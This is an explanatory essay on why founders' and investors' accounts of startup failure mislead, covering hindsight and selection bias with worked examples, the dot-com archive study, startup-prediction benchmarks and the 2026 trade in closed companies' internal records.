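Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, measured hindsight bias in 198 Americans who had tried to start a business and given up. While they were still working on their businesses, interviewers asked them how likely the business was to be operating in five years. The average answer was 77.3%. After they quit, interviewers asked what the chance of creating an operating business had been when they first got involved, and the average answer was 58.8%.

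The difference in wording makes the result more convincing in one way. A business has to open before it can survive for five years, so the original question should have produced lower answers than the later one. But people were already working on their businesses when they answered the original question, while the later question was about the very beginning. Anyone who had grown more confident before the original question could truthfully remember a lower figure, so faulty memory may not explain the whole gap.

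Individual memories were even less reliable than the averages suggest, because some people remembered being more hopeful than they had said at the time. The typical person's two answers differed by about 30 points. The correlation between the original and remembered figures was only 0.15, so one accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. People with postgraduate education showed less hindsight bias, but age and experience of running a business made no clear difference.

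The survey covered people starting businesses of all kinds and did not ask those who succeeded to recall their chances. AI founders who raised money can at least check their memories against old pitches and investor updates. If a founder writes that the market was always too small, the slides from two years earlier are better evidence of what the founder believed then.

Forgetting an overoptimistic forecast also makes it harder to correct the next one. In Cassar and Craig's sample, 86% thought another startup would have a better chance than the one they had just abandoned. Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight bias* that thinking about other possible causes of an outcome can reduce the bias. The maker of Ollie, who blamed competing assistants, could ask why families might have stopped using it even without those competitors.

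Hindsight cannot explain every common answer, because founders worry about some of the same causes before they fail. When the investment firm First Round Capital surveyed more than 700 founders in 2016, they most often said their companies might fail because they couldn't raise more money, according to Fortune (2016). Running out of capital also ranks first in CB Insights' latest tally of actual failures. Neither answer explains why investors would refuse to provide more.

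### Whom founders and investors blame

*Differing perceptions of new venture failure* (Zacharakis, Meyer and DeCastro, 1999) compared how founders and venture capitalists explained startup failures. The founders admitted that causes inside the company had contributed, while the investors blamed outside causes. Psychologists who study how people explain events expect a different pattern, in which people take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. Both groups were more likely to blame the company when they discussed other people's failures.

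This study was exploratory, so it cannot show how often founders and investors disagree in this way, but it gives a reason to suspect bias in investors' accounts as well as founders'. An investor may have chosen the founders, sat on the board and approved the spending. Investors can more easily tell their fund's backers that the market turned than that the fund chose badly.

Investors say something different when they discuss their work in general. *How do venture capitalists make decisions*, a survey of 885 venture capitalists by Paul Gompers and others, found that they attributed a startup's success or failure more to its team than to its business. The two results are compatible because a general question is mostly about other people's companies.

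What founders tell a researcher in confidence may also differ from what they publish. *Venture Failure, Stigma, and Impression Management* (Shepherd and Haynie, 2011) offers a theory of how founders try to control what others think of them after a failure. They can blame the economy, or they can admit to a mistake that does little harm to their reputation. For example, a founder can write "We should have charged sooner" and promise not to repeat the mistake, but admitting "I ignored the engineers who told me it didn't work" could make it much harder to hire engineers again.

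In Wilbur Labs' *Why startups fail* (2026), founders blamed external and internal causes about equally. Asked why their company had failed or needed to pivot, 45% cited competition and changes in the market, and 44% cited problems with technology or the product. The answers cover both failures and pivots, so some come from founders whose companies are doing well.

### What others make of the story

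Adam Smith gave several reasons for the failure of his coding assistant, Kite, but a list of failed startups may give only one, chosen by whoever shortened the story. Tom Eisenmann, a Harvard Business School professor who studies startup failure, says in Startup Savant's *Harvard's Tom Eisenmann Reveals the Real Reasons Startups Fail* that observers oversimplify causes and give too much weight to personality.

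Knowing the result also changes how people describe a decision. In a 2004 article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jerker Denrell, who studied how organisations learn from one another, points out that people call the same behaviour visionary when it works and reckless when it does not. Kite gave its product away for years before charging, and critics said it had waited too long. Yupp's rival Arena also waited, for about two years, but it now looks patient because its revenue then grew quickly.

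### Denrell's argument about missing failures

In 2003 Denrell argued that people learn false lessons about management because they mostly see companies that survived. Failed companies disappear, and business books concentrate on successful ones. This makes risky practices look better than they are, even if those practices don't improve companies' average performance.

Suppose 100 cautious startups each make a profit of $1 million. Another 100 each bet everything on one large product. Half of these make $3 million each, and the other half lose $1 million each and close.

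| | Cautious startups | Bold startups |
|---|---|---|
| Number that close | 0 | 50 |
| Average result, all companies | $1 million | $1 million |
| Average result, survivors only | $1 million | $3 million |

On average, boldness made no difference to the 200 companies' profits, but it greatly increased the risk of failure. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that boldness triples profits, while someone who read only post-mortems would conclude that it is a mistake, because every failed company was bold. An investor who owned shares in all 200 companies would have no reason to prefer the bold ones or the cautious ones, but an employee who needed a steady job would have reason to prefer a cautious one.

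Denrell concedes that including failures would not be enough to identify what makes companies succeed, because companies differ in many ways and some of what happens to them is luck.

### A trait found in 70% of failures

Lists of failures leave out the companies that survived. Suppose 600 of 1,000 AI startups close, and a researcher finds that 70% of the 600 launched a product before interviewing any customers. This links the practice to failure only if a smaller share of the 400 survivors did the same.

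| Survivors with the trait | Closure rate with the trait | Closure rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 75% | 41% |
| 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 54% | 82% |

Suppose 600 of 1,000 startups closed, and 70% of those 600 had skipped the interviews. If 70% of the survivors also skipped them, then 420 of the 700 startups that skipped the interviews closed, as did 180 of the 300 that didn't. Both rates are 60%, so skipping the interviews doesn't predict closure. If 90% of the survivors skipped them, startups that skipped the interviews were less likely to close. A study of only the failures would find the same 70% in both cases.

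A trait can also separate failures from survivors perfectly and still not help explain why companies fail. For example, no surviving company has run out of cash, because having enough cash is part of surviving.

### When one failed company in ten publishes an account

Suppose researchers want to know only what caused the failures, without comparing them with survivors. In this example, 1,000 startups closed, 300 because a large company copied their product and 700 because too few people wanted it. Founders whose product was copied are more willing to write about it, so 24% of them publish a post-mortem, compared with 4% of the others.

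| Cause | Closures | Published accounts | Share of closures | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company copied the product | 300 | 72 | 30% | 72% |
| Too few people wanted it | 700 | 28 | 70% | 28% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | | |

In this example, every founder tells the truth and the researchers label every account correctly, but the researchers still get the main cause wrong. This is selection bias, and collecting more accounts of the same kind would not remove it. With 10,000 closures and 1,000 post-mortems, 72% of the founders who wrote one would still blame a large company.

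Researchers who did not know how willing each group was to publish could only place the true share of companies whose product had been copied between 7.2% and 97.2%. It would be 7.2% if none of the 900 companies that published nothing had had their product copied, and 97.2% if all of them had.

A smaller sample can be much better. Suppose the researchers picked 100 of the closures at random and persuaded 80 of the founders to talk, and 24 of the 80 said a large company had copied them. If those 80 founders were right about the cause, the share among all 100 must be between 24% and 44%, whatever the cause was for the other 20. The 100 could still differ somewhat from the full 1,000 by chance, but researchers can estimate that error.

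### One case, opposite lessons

Even a complete and honest account can support contradictory advice. Kite closed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched. Readers can use its history to argue that founders give up too easily, because Kite quit just before AI coding became a large business, or that they hold on too long, because it spent eight years on technology that was not ready.

*The Startup World Tells Founders Both Never Quit and Fail Fast* (Walker, 2025) describes conflicting advice. To choose between the two, Kite's founder would have needed to know how similar companies did when they kept going, and he could not learn that from his own experience.

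Quincy Apparel, a clothing startup founded by two of Eisenmann's former students, shows how hard it is to find the cause of a failure, even with inside knowledge. According to Underscore VC's *Why Startups Fail*, the founders tested demand exactly as Eisenmann's courses recommend, found real customers and raised $1 million, but the company closed in 2013. Eisenmann could name many things that had gone wrong, but he "couldn't pinpoint the cause". The case could be used to argue either that such tests are worthless or that they were right about demand and the company failed for another reason.

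### Asking struggling and successful founders the same questions

Quincy's failure led Eisenmann to survey founders and chief executives of startups with differing outcomes. *Determinants of early-stage startup performance* (Eisenmann, 2020) uses answers from 470 of them. Their companies had raised $500,000 to $3 million in a first round between January 2015 and April 2018, according to Institutional Investor's *The Problematic VC Threatening Study That Has Split Harvard Professors*. He asked 47 questions, including whether the company's shares were worth more or less than in that round, and looked for which other answers were associated with a higher or lower value.

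Founders' age, education and personality had no significant connection with their companies' value. Companies did better if they had professional human resources departments, were confident of making a profit, and used "lean startup" methods to test quickly whether a business could work. TechSpace's *Why some startups do better according to Harvard* adds that the stronger companies researched customers more actively and were more likely to have pivoted about the right number of times.

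The survey included successful companies, so it avoids the problem with the 70% trait. But it cannot show whether the predictors came before a company's growth or after it. A company that is growing well will hire human resources staff, and its founder will feel confident about profit. The founder will also tend to say that the company pivoted the right number of times, because things turned out well. And with more than 40 possible predictors and the usual 5% standard of significance, about two would appear to matter by chance.

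Gompers objected that the sample was small and that successful founders may have been more willing to answer. He said that studies of tens of thousands of companies had linked success to founders having built a successful company before and having attended a top school. Eisenmann accepted that failed founders may have been less likely to reply and that his respondents probably overestimated their companies' value. His results are therefore more useful for suggesting which habits deserve a proper test than for proving that founders' backgrounds are unimportant.

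### Business plans from before the dot-com crash

Researchers don't have to rely on founders' memories if someone has kept the documents. In June 2002 David Kirsch, a professor at the University of Maryland, began archiving the records of internet startups, according to History News Network's *Lessons of Survival, From the Dot-Com Attic*.

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) used proposals from this archive that startups sent to one venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002. A startup entered the sample by asking for money, whether or not it received any and regardless of what happened to it later. The researchers kept the 788 internet companies that had built a website and offered something for sale. They then used archived web pages, news databases and searches to check which still offered their service in 2004.

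People typically guess that 90% of dot-com companies failed, according to VentureBeat's *Only half of bubble era companies out of business*, but the answer was 48%. The article also shows how a result changes when others repeat it. It says the 48% came from a random sample of companies that received venture capital in 1999, but only 14% of the 788 companies studied received any venture capital.

The 48% survival rate includes 57 companies that other firms had bought. The researchers tried to separate the successful sales from the rescues, but gave up because every announcement had been "given positive spin". If all 57 were failures, the survival rate would fall to about 40%, which is still four times what the popular guess implies.

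The researchers also found no measurable link between the money a company raised and its survival. Many investors at the time believed that internet companies had to "get big fast", before competitors could. Of the 138 companies that raised at least $3 million, half (69) had closed by the end of the study, about the same share as in the whole sample.

This does not prove the money was useless. Investors choose which companies to fund, and they may shut down a small, viable business that could never repay them, while an owner without investors would have kept it open. Survival is also a poor measure of profit. The study covers proposals to a single firm, and Goldfarb and colleagues think the archive may contain too many weak companies.

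Their larger conclusion, that the belief in getting big fast discouraged too many people from starting internet companies, has less support. They acknowledge that the high survival rate is their only statistical evidence for it. They cite Webvan, a $1 billion online grocer that expanded into many cities and failed. Someone who studied only Webvan could have concluded that people would not buy groceries online. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* compares it with FreshDirect, which sold groceries online from a single site in Queens, New York, and improved its methods before expanding. FreshDirect's survival suggests that some people did want the service, but the companies differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove that slow growth saved it.

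Someone could repeat this study for AI using the applications that an investor or startup programme received in 2023. Old websites also record a company's plans before anyone knows the result. *Measuring founding strategy* compares the text of startups' early websites with the text of established companies' websites and finds that startups that described something more distinctive later raised more money. This may mean that distinctive products do better, or only that investors like them.

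### Predicting which startups will raise money

A stricter test of a supposed lesson is whether it predicts results that the researcher has not seen. For *PHBench*, Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) collected 67,292 launches featured on Product Hunt from 2019 to 2025, of which 528 (0.78%) led to a Series A within 18 months. They trained models to identify these launches from information such as votes, comments, product category and team size.

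The final test used 13,468 launches that had been held back. Of the 50 that the best model ranked highest, five led to a Series A, whereas 50 chosen at random would have included fewer than one on average. Launch data therefore contain useful information, but the model was wrong about the other 45. Even among products that ranked first on their launch day, only 2.22% led to a Series A in time.

The test also shows how easily people find patterns that do not hold in new cases. The researchers compared 144 versions of their models on a set of launches that included only 53 successes. The version they chose scored 0.126 on that set, on a measure of how highly it ranked the successes, but only 0.037 on the launches they had held back. With so many versions, some were bound to fit the 53 successes partly by luck. Someone who looks for a common pattern in 50 post-mortems runs the same risk, and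 usually has no second set of companies to test the pattern on.

Ihlamur and colleagues overestimate how many successful companies an investor could find with the model. They suggest that the top 50 of about 2,400 launches in a quarter would include five future Series A companies. But their five came from the top 50 of 13,468, a much more selective group. In the top 100 of that larger set, the share of successes fell to 6%, so an investor who looked at the top 50 of 2,400 launches would probably find three at most.

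Launches in 2020 were also more likely to lead to a Series A (1.29%) than those in 2022 (0.50%), when money was harder to raise. Founders from those two years could write very different post-mortems about equally good products.

PHBench predicts funding rather than survival, and its records miss some companies that raised money. It also cannot show what would happen if a founder changed something. Launches with larger teams raised money more often, but listing friends as team members would not make investors more interested.

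The paper also describes VCBench, a test using 9,000 anonymised founder profiles. The AI model DeepSeek-V3 picked successful founders at six times the base rate, compared with 2.9 times for leading venture firms. This suggests that founders' careers give some indication of whether they will succeed, as Gompers argued. But if success includes raising a lot of money, such a model partly learns which résumés investors like.

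### What a good post-mortem can show

A database can record how many users Kite had and when it closed, but only someone who was there can explain that the developers who liked it did not control the budget. Bend Bulletin's *Survival lessons from archives of dot-com era* likewise argues that individual stories contain useful details that a database entry cannot capture.

Such an account describes how one thing led to another, and researchers can turn it into a question about other companies. For example, they could ask whether coding tools that sell to managers from the start keep more customers than tools that begin with individual developers. Without the account, they might not have thought to record who controlled the budget.

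One reliable case can also disprove a claim that something never happens. Yupp, which paid people to compare AI models, returned its remaining money to investors when it closed, so a startup can close before its money runs out. Kite shows that a popular product can still fail to find enough paying customers. One case cannot show how common such outcomes are.

Others can also test a founder's explanation by checking what else would be true if it were right. Suppose the founders of Phind, a search engine for programmers, said it lost its users because ChatGPT opened its web search to everyone. If they were right, Phind's traffic should have fallen faster after that change, and more in countries where ChatGPT was available than where it was not. If traffic had already been falling at the same rate, the change would be a poor explanation. A researcher could run this test on a single company,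 but would need its usage records.

### The sale of failed startups' records

Those records are now bought and sold. In April 2026, SimpleClosure began selling its clients' code and internal files through its Asset Hub service. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*, it had handled more than 150 deals by October and expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year. Surge AI, one of the buyers, uses such files to build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks.

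Some offers are much larger. The AI data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the messages, code and meeting transcripts of Warmly, an AI startup, eight days after Warmly announced that HubSpot was buying it. Warmly's chief executive refused, according to 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) ("$300,000 offered: AI starts to 'eat' the chat records of closed companies"). Google paid $10 million for the files of the bankrupt airline Spirit. The files contained about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Microsoft Teams items, according to a November court filing cited in SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026).

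The messages in files like these date from before anyone knew how the company would end, so hindsight cannot have changed them. They might show when a team first worried about a competitor, how many customers complained about errors, or whether an engineer had warned that a demonstration was misleading. Researchers could then compare a founder's post-mortem with what the founder wrote at the time.

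One precedent is Kirsch's archive, which holds documents from more than 2,000 failed and successful internet startups. Some came from a bankrupt Silicon Valley law firm, whose files a court allowed the archive to preserve, according to the Library of Congress. Anyone who registered could once use the archive, but users later had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Privacy is the most serious obstacle. Employees wrote these messages for colleagues, and customers who appear in them never agreed to take part in a study. The flight attendants' union at Spirit objected to the sale of the airline's data on these grounds. Removing names would help, but researchers often need to know who knew what. They could replace each name with a role, such as "engineer" or "investor", but in a company of five people a role identifies someone almost as well as a name.

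The files would also be biased. Founders can delete embarrassing messages before a sale, and people who expect trouble often talk by phone. Companies that closed silently and let their accounts lapse may have nothing left to sell. An AI model could read millions of messages quickly, but if researchers asked it why a company failed, it would probably find plausible reasons even in a healthy company's files.

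Researchers would therefore need files from survivors too, and these cost more. Brokers have offered operating companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for their internal records, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). If a failed startup's files cost $40,000 and a survivor's cost $350,000, the data alone for a study of 100 of each would cost $39 million. Asking for copies would be cheaper. When Google offered to buy code from Android developers in June 2026, its terms let them keep their rights and share the code with others. A startup that sold its files on similar terms could also give copies to an archive.
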